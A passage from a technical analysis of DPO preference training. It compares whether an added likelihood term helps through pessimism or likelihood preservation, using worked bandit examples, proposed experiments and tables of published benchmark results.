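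At $\beta=0.1$, the smallest weight on the likelihood term that prevents the failure is 0.016 for 20 comparisons and 0.0026 for 100. In the other version, it is 0.024 and 0.0034, so a modest likelihood term is enough in both. Rashidinejad and Tian prove a matching result for their own method, POWER, whose loss is identical to the combined loss when all responses start equally likely and have length one.

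The term works here because C is the chosen response in only one of $N$ comparisons, while the model gives it a probability of at least 21%. Raising the likelihood of all the chosen responses then lowers C's probability. With four or fewer comparisons, C makes up at least a quarter of the chosen responses, and the term can raise its probability instead. Many preference datasets have one comparison per prompt, so a bad response that wins by chance is the only chosen response for its prompt. The term then reinforces the mistake unless training on other prompts corrects it.

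When all responses start equally likely, the example favors the pessimism explanation. DPO raises the probability of A from 0.33 to 0.42 and hardly changes the average log-probability of chosen responses, yet adding the supervised term raises the expected reward by another 0.15. When training starts from the best policy, DPO lowers the probabilities of A and B from 0.42 to 0.33 each, and the worst response gains the probability they lose, so both explanations predict that the term helps.

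In the second case, C is the only good response, with a reward of 1, but it loses to A by chance in the single comparison. The starting model is already the best policy, worth 0.58. DPO lowers C's logit to the minimum, and the value drops to 0.33. The theorem for this case does list DPO with the likelihood term, which fails at every weight. The published proof mistakenly counts C as the chosen response in the comparison that A won. Correcting this error strengthens the conclusion, because C is never a chosen response and so the likelihood term always pushes it down.

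Pessimism cannot fix this failure because it guarantees only that the learned policy will match policies that the data cover. POWER fails in the same way. Rashidinejad and Tian therefore add "dynamic labels", which shrink the updates on rarely compared pairs so that the model keeps its original preference between them.

### The two cases as language-model tests

The same accidents can happen when training a language model. For each of 1,000 prompts, the experimenter fixes three responses and draws 20 labels, 19 comparing A with B and one comparing A with C. If the gold reward of A exceeds that of C by 1, C will win in about 270 prompts. These wins happen by chance, so the experimenter doesn't need to rig the labels, and the remaining prompts serve as a control within the same training run. The C responses should differ in kind from prompt to prompt, because if they all shared a recognizable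 flaw, the model would learn about it from the prompts where C lost and correct for C's accidental wins.

Pessimism predicts that the term helps mostly on prompts where C won. To exclude the effect of displacement, the three responses should be dissimilar, and the analysis should separate out the prompts where A gained probability under plain DPO. A benefit on those prompts would be hard to explain by likelihood preservation.

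For the second case, C should be the best response and the one the reference model is most likely to produce. In the prompts where C loses its only comparison, neither explanation predicts a benefit. If training stops early, the term should worsen the result by lowering C's probability faster. Running both cases at the same $\lambda$ would measure how much the protection against bad responses that win by chance harms good responses that lose by chance.

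### Dataset size and the best weight

The smallest weight that fixes the first bandit case falls as $1/N$. The recommended weight under the pessimism theory is larger and, at fixed $\beta$, falls only as $1/\sqrt N$. Likelihood preservation implies no rule for how the weight should change with $N$.

To test this, the experimenter can take nested random subsets of 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 pairs from one pool, which keeps the mix of prompts, coverage and label noise the same on average. The best $\lambda$ should fall by a factor of eight across this range, giving a slope of −0.5 on a log-log plot of the best $\lambda$ against the number of pairs. If each estimate of the best $\lambda$ is uncertain by a factor of 1.5, the slope has a standard error of about 0.13, so a true slope of −0.5 would be almost four standard errors from zero.

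Estimating the best weight with that precision requires a fine grid because the optimum is shallow. Doubling the weight from its best value raises the weight-dependent part of the theoretical bound by only 25%. Fitting a smooth curve to the scores at seven or eight weights, each twice the last, is therefore better than picking the weight with the highest score.

Training for a fixed number of steps repeats a small dataset more often than a large one. At a batch size of 128, 500 steps make one pass over 64,000 pairs but 64 passes over 1,000 pairs. That much repetition could itself cause displacement, so the experimenter should report the best weight both at a fixed number of steps and at each run's best checkpoint.

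A slope near −0.5 would support pessimism only moderately, since most forms of regularization need less weight as the amount of data grows. A zero or positive slope would be more informative, because the theory doesn't readily explain it.

Published weights say little about the rule.

| Training run | Pairs | Weight used | Values tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Zephyr-beta | about 60,000 | $\eta=0.005$ | not reported |
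| Liu and colleagues, Zephyr-gemma | about 7,000 | $\eta=0.005$ | not reported |
| *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* | about 61,000 | 0.03 | 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 |
| Rashidinejad and Tian, POWER with dynamic labels | about 7,000 | $\eta=0.001$, $\beta=10$ | $\eta$: 0.0005, 0.001 |
| Rashidinejad and Tian, POWER with dynamic labels | about 61,000 | $\eta=0.001$, $\beta=1$ | $\eta$: 0.0005, 0.001 |

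For the two Zephyr datasets, the square-root rule implies values of $\eta$ that differ by a factor of 2.9. If the optima lay above and below 0.005 by the same factor, using 0.005 for both would raise the relevant part of the bound by only about 15% on each dataset, which an ordinary search could easily miss. Liu and colleagues chose $\eta$ by validation loss, and if that loss included the likelihood term, it automatically favored smaller weights.

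The two runs may not have used the same $\lambda$. If the code multiplied $\eta$ by $\beta$, and $\beta$ was 0.01 for Zephyr-beta and 0.05 for Zephyr-gemma, then $\lambda$ was five times larger on the smaller dataset. Pessimism also predicts a larger $\lambda$ on the smaller dataset, but this difference would only reflect the recommended settings for $\beta$.

The grid of weights in *Mitigating Mismatch* is too coarse to help, because most neighboring values differ by a factor of about three. The best weight, 0.03, raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 score from 24.3% to 26.1% and left the ordinary win rate at 21.9%. Because the units of $\lambda$ are uncertain, the published best value for UltraFeedback could be anywhere from 0.00005 to 0.03, a range far wider than the effect in question.

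The POWER settings give the theory only weak support. The product $\eta\beta$ is ten times smaller on the dataset that is almost nine times larger, which is close to the $1/N$ rule for the case where $\beta$ also shrinks. But the whole change comes from $\beta$, because the same $\eta$ performed best at both sizes. The search covered only four values of $\beta$ and two of $\eta$.

### Full coverage on a closed set of responses

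More pairs reduce uncertainty gradually, but a small closed set of responses can remove it altogether. The experimenter fixes eight responses for each of 200 prompts and compares all 28 pairs. With 50 labels per pair, a Bradley-Terry fit would estimate the reward gap between two similar responses with a standard error of about 0.14. Training on the exact probability $p$ that the first response beats the second removes even this error:

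$$-\,p\log\sigma(h_1-h_2)-(1-p)\log\sigma(h_2-h_1).$$

The likelihood term can then weight each response by how often it wins.

Even when the data cover every response on the list, the model can still write other text. Kim and colleagues prove that the DPO loss does not determine the total probability of the compared responses. If the eight responses share 90% of the probability at one minimum of the loss, halving the probability of each and spreading the remaining 55% over any other text gives another minimum. A likelihood term that prevented this shift to other text would help under either explanation.

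The remedy is to rescale the probabilities of the eight responses to sum to one, both in the likelihood term and in the grading. This doesn't change the DPO loss, because the scaling factor cancels in the difference between log-probabilities. Any remaining benefit must come from how the model divides probability among the listed responses.

The experimenter can compute exactly the best policy on the list under the KL penalty and measure how far each trained model falls short of it. With exact win probabilities, this policy also minimizes the DPO loss, so pessimism has nothing to correct on the training prompts, and adding the term can only move the exact solution away from the best policy. The term could still help by preserving likelihood, because harmful displacement can occur before training converges, especially on lists of similar responses.

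If the likelihood term clearly helped on the training prompts, that would be strong evidence against pessimism as the whole explanation. If it didn't help, that would count against preservation only if plain DPO had moved probability to worse responses on the list. Scores on new prompts cannot replace this test, because the rewards would again be uncertain.

### Pairs from the reference model and from other models

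In practice, coverage depends largely on where the responses come from. If pessimism explains the improvement, the supervised term should help more when the pairs come from other models, because those pairs provide less information about the responses the model in training will produce. Yan and colleagues' results suggest that such pairs may also cause more displacement.

Rashidinejad and Tian compared DPO with and without the term on both existing and sampled data. For existing data, they started from a Llama-3-8B base model that they had fine-tuned themselves. For sampled data, they started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, sampled several responses per prompt and paired the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest. Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval 2.0, uses a GPT-4 judge to compare a model's answers with a stronger model's answers.

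| Preference data | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled: DPO | With the term | Arena-Hard: DPO | With the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing, about 7,000 pairs | 18.5% | 18.3% | 10.0% | 7.9% |
| Sampled, about 7,000 pairs | 40.9% | 39.9% | 29.6% | 27.0% |
| Existing, about 61,000 pairs | 22.5% | 19.1% | 13.3% | 9.5% |
| Sampled, about 61,000 pairs | 44.2% | 46.0% | 38.4% | 39.0% |

The term helped only with the large sampled dataset, where pessimism predicts the smallest benefit. If data from other models cause more displacement, preservation does not predict this pattern either. The pattern may instead result from poor tuning. The search included $\lambda=0.0005$, which at $\beta=0.1$ is a hundredth of DPO's initial gradient on the chosen log-probability and should give nearly the same model as plain DPO, so a well-chosen weight should not have lowered the AlpacaEval score by 3.4 points.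 Rashidinejad and Tian selected settings by how well each model ranked validation pairs, which Rafailov and colleagues found to be a poor guide to win rates.

The pattern reverses on academic benchmarks. With 7,000 existing pairs, the term raised the average over eight benchmarks from 53.7% to 56.2%, and GSM8K accuracy from 32.5% to 42.1%. With 7,000 sampled pairs, it lowered the average from 63.0% to 60.8%. These results fit both explanations. They also fit imitation, since a base model with little fine-tuning has more to learn from good answers. Because whether the term helps depends on the benchmark, we can only determine which result to believe by using a gold reward that also labeled the pairs.

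Kim and colleagues kept the starting model fixed and replaced the chosen responses in UltraFeedback with the reference model's own best samples. The new model beat the one trained on the original data 52.7% of the time. However, the replacement changed the quality of the chosen responses as well as their source, and the experiment did not include the likelihood term.

A cleaner comparison would use one starting model and match the two sources prompt by prompt on the gold rewards of both responses. It would also use only pairs with low CHES scores, so that plain DPO causes little displacement with either source. If the likelihood term then helped more with other models' responses, that would support pessimism as the explanation.

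## Changing which responses the term is applied to

A second kind of experiment keeps the preference data fixed and changes the anchors, which are the responses the likelihood term is applied to. If the term works through pessimism, any anchors that the comparisons cover should do, but if it works by preserving likelihood, the anchors must keep the likelihood of the chosen responses from falling. The two explanations differ most on rejected responses, which the data cover just as well as chosen ones but label as worse. Published work offers little guidance on which anchors to use, and Cen and colleagues list that choice as a question their theory leaves open.

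### Five kinds of anchor

Every run uses the same pairs, with both responses sampled from the reference model. Only the text whose log-probability the term raises differs:

- the chosen response of each pair
- a fresh sample from the reference model for the same prompt
- the rejected response of each pair
- the chosen or the rejected response, picked at random with equal odds
- passages of ordinary text that have nothing to do with the prompts

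The unrelated passages keep their own contexts, because placing them after the training prompts would teach the model to answer with nonsense. They control for any effect an extra supervised gradient might have regardless of its content, such as slowing the drift of the parameters.

| Anchors | Pessimism predicts | Preservation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | benefit | benefit |
| Reference samples | benefit, if the comparisons cover them | little, unless they also raise chosen responses |
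| Rejected | benefit at a small weight | harm |
| Even mix | benefit | less benefit than with chosen anchors |
| Unrelated text | no benefit | no benefit |

Sampling the pairs from the reference model matters for the rejected anchors. If stronger models wrote the dataset, even the rejected response may be better than what the model in training would produce, and imitating it could help. When both responses come from the reference model, the rejected one is usually the worse of two ordinary samples, so if the term works through imitation, applying it to that response should do harm.

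With this data, the even mix and the fresh samples follow the same distribution, because picking one of two reference samples at random yields a reference sample. If the two conditions give different results, the cause must be that the mix reuses the responses in the comparisons, which DPO is also pushing up or down.

### Matching the size of the added gradient

The same λ does not give every anchor the same influence. Choosing each λ so that the added gradients are equally large at the start of training does not work for reference samples. Training starts from the reference model, and the gradient of a model's log-probability averages to zero over its own samples, so the term has no average effect until training changes the model.

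The experimenter can instead measure the gradients at a checkpoint halfway through a plain DPO run. They should average the gradients over several thousand anchors before computing the size of the result, because sampling noise alone can make the average from a small batch look large. If single-anchor gradients have a typical size of 1, noise contributes about 0.016 to the size of an average over 4,096 anchors.

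Each anchor type needs its own search over λ, starting from the matched weights and using the same number of runs, because the best weight may differ between types. For rejected responses, the search must include small values. DPO's downward push on the rejected log-probability starts at $\beta/2$ and weakens from there, so a λ above $\beta/2$ would outweigh it from the first step.

### A four-response example

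A small problem with an exact solution shows what each anchor does. It has no prompt and four responses, a, b, c and d. The reference model gives a and b a probability of 0.2 each, and c and d 0.3 each. The data contain one comparison, in which a beat b. Here $\beta=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$.

Let $s=\pi(a)+\pi(b)$ be the total probability of the pair and $u=\pi(a)/s$ the share of it that goes to a. The reference probabilities of a and b cancel, so the DPO loss is $\log(1+\pi(b)/\pi(a))=-\log u$. If the anchors are a, b, c and d with frequencies $w_a,w_b,w_c,w_d$, the combined loss is

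$$-\log u-\lambda\big[(w_a+w_b)\log s+w_a\log u+w_b\log(1-u)+w_c\log\pi(c)+w_d\log\pi(d)\big].$$

A weighted sum of log-probabilities is largest when the probabilities equal the weights. The minimum therefore has $\pi(c)=w_c$, $\pi(d)=w_d$ and $s=w_a+w_b$. Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives

$$u=\frac{1+\lambda w_a}{1+\lambda(w_a+w_b)}.$$

For reference samples, $s=0.4$ and $u=1.02/1.04$, so a gets 0.392 and b gets 0.008. For rejected anchors, $s=1$ and $u=1/1.1$.

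The last two columns of the table give the expected true reward when a is worth 1 and b is worth 0.5. The unseen responses, c and d, are both worth 0 in the first of these columns, and are worth 2 and 1 respectively in the second.

| Anchors | a | b | c | d | Reward if c = 0, d = 0 | Reward if c = 2, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (reference model, untrained) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
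| Chosen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Even mix | 0.955 | 0.045 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Rejected | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Reference samples | 0.392 | 0.008 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 1.30 |

Unrelated text has no effect here, and the minimizers are the same as those of plain DPO. They are all the policies that assign zero probability to b and positive probability to a. Such a policy's expected reward could be almost anything between the rewards of the worst and best remaining responses.

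The choice of anchors determines the baseline against which the policy is safe. With reference samples, the policy beats the reference model by about 0.1 regardless of the values of c and d, because it leaves their probabilities unchanged and only moves probability from b to a. With chosen anchors, the policy is as good as always answering a, which is much better than the reference model in one case and worse in the other. Reference samples do better than chosen anchors only when the average value of c and d is above about 1.01, which means that the unseen responses are better on average than the chosen response, a.

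As in the three-response example, a benefit from reference samples would not refute the preservation explanation, because they also raise the likelihood of the chosen response, here from 0.2 to 0.392. Changing the anchors can separate the explanations only if the chosen likelihood falls with plain DPO and stays low with at least one of the other anchors, so the experimenter needs to measure it.

Applying the term to reference samples is the most likely to leave it low. With one free parameter per response and pairs that share no responses, the argument above applies to each pair separately, so every pair keeps its original total probability at the exact minimum. A chosen response can therefore gain at most the probability that the rejected response in its pair loses. In a language model with shared parameters, training on reference samples does not raise the probability of chosen responses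 on average at the start, so it may not counteract an early fall.

### Rejected responses as anchors

In the four-response example, the rejected-anchor term splits into two parts:

$$-\lambda\log\pi(b)=-\lambda\log s-\lambda\log(1-u).$$

The first part keeps probability on the pair and removes c and d. Chosen anchors contribute the same part. The second part is λ times the DPO loss for the same pair with its label reversed. Adding it has the same effect as training on data in which a fraction $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of the labels, here 9%, are reversed. This is label smoothing, a common method for limiting overconfidence.

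Label smoothing can improve a model trained on noisy labels, with or without pessimism. A test of rejected anchors therefore needs another control, plain DPO with smoothed labels and no likelihood term. The equivalence is exact only when $\beta=1$ and the reference probabilities are equal, so the experimenter should tune the amount of smoothing separately. Only a gain beyond what smoothing provides is evidence for pessimism.

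The preservation explanation has a difficulty here too, because in a lone pair that suffers displacement, rejected anchors raise the chosen response faster than chosen anchors do. The same holds for many pairs at once. Let $g_{w,i}$ be the gradient of the chosen log-probability in pair $i$, and $g_{l,j}$ that of the rejected log-probability in pair $j$. At the start of training DPO gives all pairs equal weight, so a full-batch step lowers chosen response $i$ only if

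$$\sum_j\langle g_{w,i},g_{l,j}\rangle>\sum_j\langle g_{w,i},g_{w,j}\rangle.$$

The left side is proportional to the rate at which rejected anchors raise that response's likelihood, and the right side to the rate for chosen anchors. So whenever plain DPO begins by lowering the likelihood of a chosen response, rejected anchors raise it faster than chosen anchors of the same weight. Using pairs with dissimilar responses weakens this effect within a pair, but similarities between pairs can still produce it.

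Interpreting the result therefore requires the likelihood of both the chosen and rejected responses. If rejected anchors raise the gold reward beyond the smoothing control while chosen responses stay as unlikely as under plain DPO, preservation cannot explain the gain. If the chosen likelihood recovers along with the gold reward, either explanation could be right. If rejected anchors lower the gold reward at every weight, including very small ones, that would count against pessimism, provided that chosen anchors helped in the same setting.

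### Reference samples and the direction of the KL divergence

With reference samples as anchors, the likelihood term is a KL divergence plus a constant:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)+\text{the entropy of }\pi_{\text{ref}}.$$

The entropy does not depend on the trained model. The divergence is from the reference model to the trained model, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. DPO is derived from an objective that uses the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which penalizes different changes.

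| Change, with the other responses rescaled | KL from reference to trained | KL from trained to reference |
|---|---|---|
| A rare response rises from 0.001 to 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.76 |
| A common response falls from 0.2 to 0.0001 | 1.34 | 0.22 |

The added term mainly penalizes the model when responses it used to give become rare. Overoptimization often looks more like the first row, where a response the reference model almost never gave becomes common. In that case, the added term is the weaker of the two.

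It can still help because DPO's own penalty has so little effect. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves that if each response has its own parameter and no response appears in two pairs, the DPO loss is lowest when rejected responses have zero probability and chosen ones have any probability above zero. A larger β only slows the approach to such a policy, whereas adding the KL divergence from the reference model changes where training ends.

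Fisch and colleagues derive this loss from a worst-case problem much like the one Liu and colleagues start from, with the reference model as the baseline. The plausible reward functions are those whose DPO loss is close to the minimum, and each has its own best policy. The pessimistic solution is whichever of these policies is closest to the reference model, measured from the reference to the policy. Fisch and colleagues note that the penalty they began with is measured in the opposite direction.

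Their experimental setup can be reused to compare anchors. They trained an "oracle" reward model on the Reddit summarization data, relabeled every pair with it and used it to grade the results. In the relabeled data, the longer summary won 61% of the time among pairs that differed clearly in length. They then built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. A model trained on these sets can learn a false link between length and quality, and the oracle's grades show how much this harms its summaries. On the biased sets, they emphasize the advantage of methods that train the model to match an explicit reward model. These methods have that advantage with or without the KL term, so the result does not show what the term contributes to ordinary DPO.

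Keeping the model close to the reference model also preserves the reference model's mistakes. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* compared three reference models based on Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. Even the one already trained on preferences gave the rejected response the higher probability in about 45% of pairs. On those pairs, samples from the reference model favor the response that the labels reject.

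### Crossing the anchors with the source of the data

The theoretical case for reference samples is weaker when other models wrote the data. Liu and colleagues divide how often the policy and the baseline together produce a pair of responses by how often that pair occurs in the data, and bound the coverage coefficient by the largest such ratio. If responses typical of the reference model are rare in the data, the bound becomes very large, even if the data cover a good policy well.

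The experimenter should therefore test chosen, rejected and reference-sample anchors on two datasets, one with responses written by the reference model and one with responses written by other models. With a plain DPO baseline for each dataset and four seeds, this takes 32 runs after tuning. If pessimism explains the improvement, reference samples should lose much of their benefit on the data from other models, while chosen and rejected anchors should keep theirs because the data always cover them.

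The preservation account could also predict part of this pattern. Reference samples resemble the chosen responses more closely when the reference model wrote both, so applying the term to those samples may do more to keep the chosen responses likely. A third dataset would help to separate the two accounts. Half its pairs would contain only the other models' responses, and the other half would pair one of their responses with a reference sample. This would improve coverage of the reference samples without making them more like the other models' responses. If applying the term to reference samples then helps more, and the other models' chosen responses are no more likely than before, coverage is the better explanation.

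### Reversing the sign

When the model collects new labels during training, the theory behind pessimism implies optimism instead, which makes λ negative. The term then lowers the likelihood of the anchors so that the model tries uncertain responses.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) shows why collecting labels may not be enough without such a push. It constructs a two-response problem in which the reference model rarely gives the better response. Ordinary online DPO samples pairs from its current policy, so it may never see that response. With constant probability, every policy it produces remains at least 1/8 below the best achievable value for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, which is about 6 rounds at $\beta=0.05$ and about 134,000 at $\beta=0.01$. The paper's method, XPO, compares a response from the current policy with a reference sample and adds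 a term that lowers the likelihood of the reference samples. In a small experiment, XPO matched other online versions of DPO with much less preference data.

The choice of anchor matters even more with a negative weight. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give an example with three responses, one worth 1 and two worth 0. The initial policy chooses among them uniformly, and most of the anchors are the good response. With probability 4/9, neither response in the first comparison is the good one. The data then contain no information about the good response, while the negative term pushes its probability down to at most $e^{-r_{\max}/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward the method allows. Later comparisons are still between the two bad responses.

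With probability at least 16%, the policy's value stays at least 0.5 below the best value until round $\tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$, no matter how small the term's weight is. For $r_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, that is about 11,000 rounds. So a negative weight on chosen responses could fail even if optimism is the right principle.

Comparing each new response with an anchor avoids this problem but can cause another. In Li and Yan's second example, the reference model nearly always gives a worthless response. Two much better responses beat it almost every time, so the labels give little information about which of the two is better. Li and Yan solve this by using the current policy as the anchor and comparing its responses with those of the previous policy. Chen and colleagues present this as a refinement of VPO because it removes the exponential dependence on $r_{\max}/\beta$ from the guarantee.

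### VPO's online results

Cen and colleagues tested the negative sign in two experiments with language models. In the first, a small PaLM 2 model was trained for 5,000 steps to summarize Reddit posts, while a larger one labeled its samples. VPO's win rate against the starting model fluctuated more than online DPO's but ended higher, and VPO did better in direct comparisons when the exploration weight was larger. The larger model also served as the judge, which is appropriate if its preferences count as the true reward.

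The term was weak for most of that run. Its highest initial weight was $\alpha=0.1$, which was divided by the square root of the number of steps, and β was also 0.1. If the code averages both parts of the loss, the term's effective weight was 0.01 at the first step and 0.001 after about 100 steps, compared with an initial weight of 0.05 on the DPO gradient.

The second experiment split UltraFeedback into four parts and trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model with plain DPO on the first, then with three rounds of VPO on the others. A small ranking model labeled new responses in each VPO round.

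| Round | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled: DPO | VPO | MT-Bench: DPO | VPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.53% | 22.53% | 7.53 | 7.50 |
| 2 | 22.12% | 21.84% | 7.55 | 7.62 |
| 3 | 22.19% | 22.15% | 7.46 | 7.61 |

VPO led DPO by two points on AlpacaEval after the first round, but the two were almost tied by the third. VPO still led on MT-Bench, by 0.15 on a ten-point scale. The comparison also favored VPO slightly, because Cen and colleagues tried two ways of ranking responses and reported the better checkpoint, while the DPO scores came from another paper. Exploration may have helped the model learn faster, but there is little evidence that it improved the final result.

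Neither experiment isolates the effect of the term's sign. In the online setting, the term lowered the likelihood of its anchors, which were rejected responses. In the ARC experiments with fixed data, it raised the likelihood of its anchors, which were correct answers. DPO already pushes in these directions, so both changes could help for reasons unrelated to optimism or pessimism.

Their simulations with separate logits avoid this problem by anchoring on reference samples in both settings. With a well-chosen weight, the negative term reduced the total loss of reward in the long run but increased it slightly during the first 100 rounds. A short online experiment might therefore show only the reward lost to exploration.

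### A run with three signs

A better test keeps the anchors fixed while changing the sign of the term's weight. The experimenter trains with a positive weight and a negative weight of the same size, using either chosen responses or reference samples as anchors. A zero-weight run serves as the baseline for both, giving five conditions. Each condition runs once on a fixed dataset and once with fresh labels, where the gold reward is used to label two new samples per prompt in every round. Both settings use the same total number of comparisons. Four seeds bring the total to 40 runs.

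| Condition | Fixed data | Fresh labels every round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive weight on chosen responses | Both: benefit | Pessimism: little benefit, or harm. Preservation: benefit while harmful displacement continues |
| Negative weight on reference samples | Both: no benefit | Pessimism: benefit. Preservation: no benefit |

The other two nonzero conditions, a positive weight on reference samples and a negative weight on chosen responses, show whether an effect comes from the sign of the weight or from the responses the term is applied to. Pang and colleagues' gains from a positive term over repeated rounds somewhat favor likelihood preservation in the upper right cell, but they did not test a negative weight.

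When the weight is negative, the term needs a limit, because the loss can decrease without bound as an anchor's probability approaches zero and its log-probability goes to negative infinity. The theory avoids this by restricting rewards to a fixed range. In practice, the experimenter can stop applying the term to an anchor once its log-probability has fallen by a set amount, and should report how often this happens.

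If the negative weight helps, the experimenter can test whether exploration is the reason by taking the comparisons from each online run and training a new model on them with plain DPO, starting from the reference model. Optimism should improve the comparisons collected during the run, though its direct effect on the policy may be harmful. If the data from the negative-weight run produce a better model, exploration was the cause. If the advantage disappears, the term was changing the policy in some other way. The experimenter can then use the same data for a final run with a positive weight, since in theory pessimism is preferable again once labeling has stopped.

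## Testing whether the benefit survives when one mechanism is removed

Another kind of experiment produces one mechanism's effect by other means, then adds the likelihood term to see whether it still helps. If a modified version of DPO already keeps chosen responses from losing probability, the term cannot help by preserving their likelihood. Any remaining benefit would then be evidence for pessimism, provided that runs with supervised training alone have ruled out imitation as the cause. The reverse test supplies pessimism in some other way, so any remaining benefit is evidence for likelihood preservation. Published studies usually compare these alternatives with the likelihood term instead of combining them with it.

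### Filtering out similar pairs

Razin and colleagues tested filtering on a task where displacement does obvious harm. They took prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should refuse, and sampled two responses to each from the model they were about to train. A judge model classified the responses. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal, and a reward model broke ties. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals.

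DPO on these pairs made the models less safe, although no label favored a harmful response over a refusal. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Adding the likelihood term prevented the drop. Training with plain DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores raised the refusal rate more than adding the term did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but the rate fell again when more were kept.

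This is good evidence that displacement caused the harm. The filtered pairs are a subset of the original ones, so they can't contain more information about harmful responses. If DPO had failed because too few comparisons involved those responses, discarding 95% of the data should not have helped. Breaking ties at random led to similar results, which suggests the harm didn't come from misleading tie-breaking labels, such as a reward model preferring the more accommodating of two refusals. A smaller dataset may also mean fewer updates, which could explain a smaller fall in the refusal rate but not a rise.

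The experiment is less informative about why the likelihood term works. Most of the chosen responses were refusals, so supervised training on them would teach a model to refuse even without DPO. The main comparison included neither a supervised-only run nor a run that added the term to the filtered pairs. A complete version needs both runs, plus one on a random 5% of the pairs to control for dataset size. It also needs prompts hard enough that filtering alone leaves the refusal rate well below 100%, so that the term has room to help.

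### Holding up the chosen likelihood within the loss

DPO-Positive leaves the data alone and changes the loss. In place of the difference between the two implicit rewards, it uses

$$h_w-h_l-\mu\beta\,\max\!\Big(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\Big).$$

The penalty has weight $\mu$ and applies only when the chosen response has become less likely than it was at the start. While the penalty applies, the chosen response keeps losing probability only if $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ exceeds $(1+\mu)\|g_w\|^2$. In plain DPO, the threshold is $\|g_w\|^2$.

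*Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* (2024) reports that a penalty weight of 0.5 reduced the fall in chosen log-probability and a weight of 5 prevented it throughout training. But with the larger weight, the implicit reward ranked considerably fewer pairs correctly than under DPO. This drop suggests that the penalty also interfered with learning the preferences, although ranking accuracy is a poor guide to response quality.

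The penalty also doesn't guarantee that the preferred response keeps its starting probability, because it sits inside the logistic function and weakens as the model learns to separate the pair. In the three-response example, the loss still reaches zero whenever b has zero probability, however small the probability of a. A separate penalty added to the DPO loss, such as $\mu\max(0,\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x))$, doesn't weaken in this way. But in the example it still allows c a probability of 0.55, so the expected reward could be as low as 0.45. Adding the likelihood term raises the expected reward to 1. That gain doesn't come from repairing displacement, because the separate penalty already kept a from falling below its starting probability.

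Finding no remaining benefit would not refute pessimism, because a floor at the starting probability already supplies some pessimism. With chosen responses as anchors, the penalty in the pessimism theory applies to the policy's apparent advantage over those responses, and the floor keeps this advantage at or below zero.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, proposed multiplying the rejected response's implicit reward by a number $f$ between 0 and 1. The difference inside the loss becomes

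$$h_w-f\,h_l=f\,(h_w-h_l)+(1-f)\,h_w.$$

The right-hand side is DPO with a smaller $\beta$ plus a bonus for the likelihood of the chosen response. The chosen response loses probability only when $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle/\|g_w\|^2$ exceeds $1/f$, which is 2 at $f=0.5$ and 1.05 at $f=0.95$. Unlike a floor, the bonus keeps pushing the chosen response's probability up even when it is above its starting value. DPO-Shift is therefore too similar to the likelihood term to remove displacement cleanly, but its results show the effect of deliberately varying the chosen likelihood.

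Yang and colleagues trained two models on UltraFeedback and had GPT-4o score them on MT-Bench.

| $f$ | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |

With DPO-Shift at $f=0.95$, the typical token of a held-out chosen response had a probability of about 22%, compared with 5% under DPO, but neither model scored higher on MT-Bench at that setting. Most of the likelihood that chosen responses lost under DPO apparently did not matter for this kind of conversation, which is evidence against the preservation explanation there. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise. DPO-Shift beat DPO in direct comparisons when $f$ was close to 1, but the judge also considered how close each answer was to the dataset's reference answer, which favors imitation.

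Setting $f$ above 1 has the opposite effect, because the loss then decreases when both responses become less likely together. At $f=1.05$, Llama 3-8B soon produced unreadable text. A large enough drop in likelihood is therefore harmful, though ordinary DPO may never cause one that large.

### A separate logit for each response

The likelihood term also helped in the ten-response bandit problem of Cen and colleagues, where each response has its own logit, so shared parameters can't cause displacement. This isn't clean evidence for pessimism, because a chosen response can still lose probability. That can't happen with a single pair, but here each response appears in many pairs. Suppose a beats b once and b beats c once. The two updates to b's logit cancel, while a's logit rises and c's falls. Training eventually puts almost all the probability on a, so b loses nearly all of its probability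 even though it was chosen in one pair.

Such falls can be correct, as noted earlier, and they can also barely show in the average. Suppose three equally likely responses have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, with $\beta=1$ as in the bandit. Given unlimited comparisons, the best policy raises the log-probability of the first by 0.42 and lowers those of the others by 0.08 and 0.58. Weighted by how often each response wins, the average change is −0.003. The average would therefore show almost no displacement, even though two of the three responses become less likely and both are sometimes chosen.

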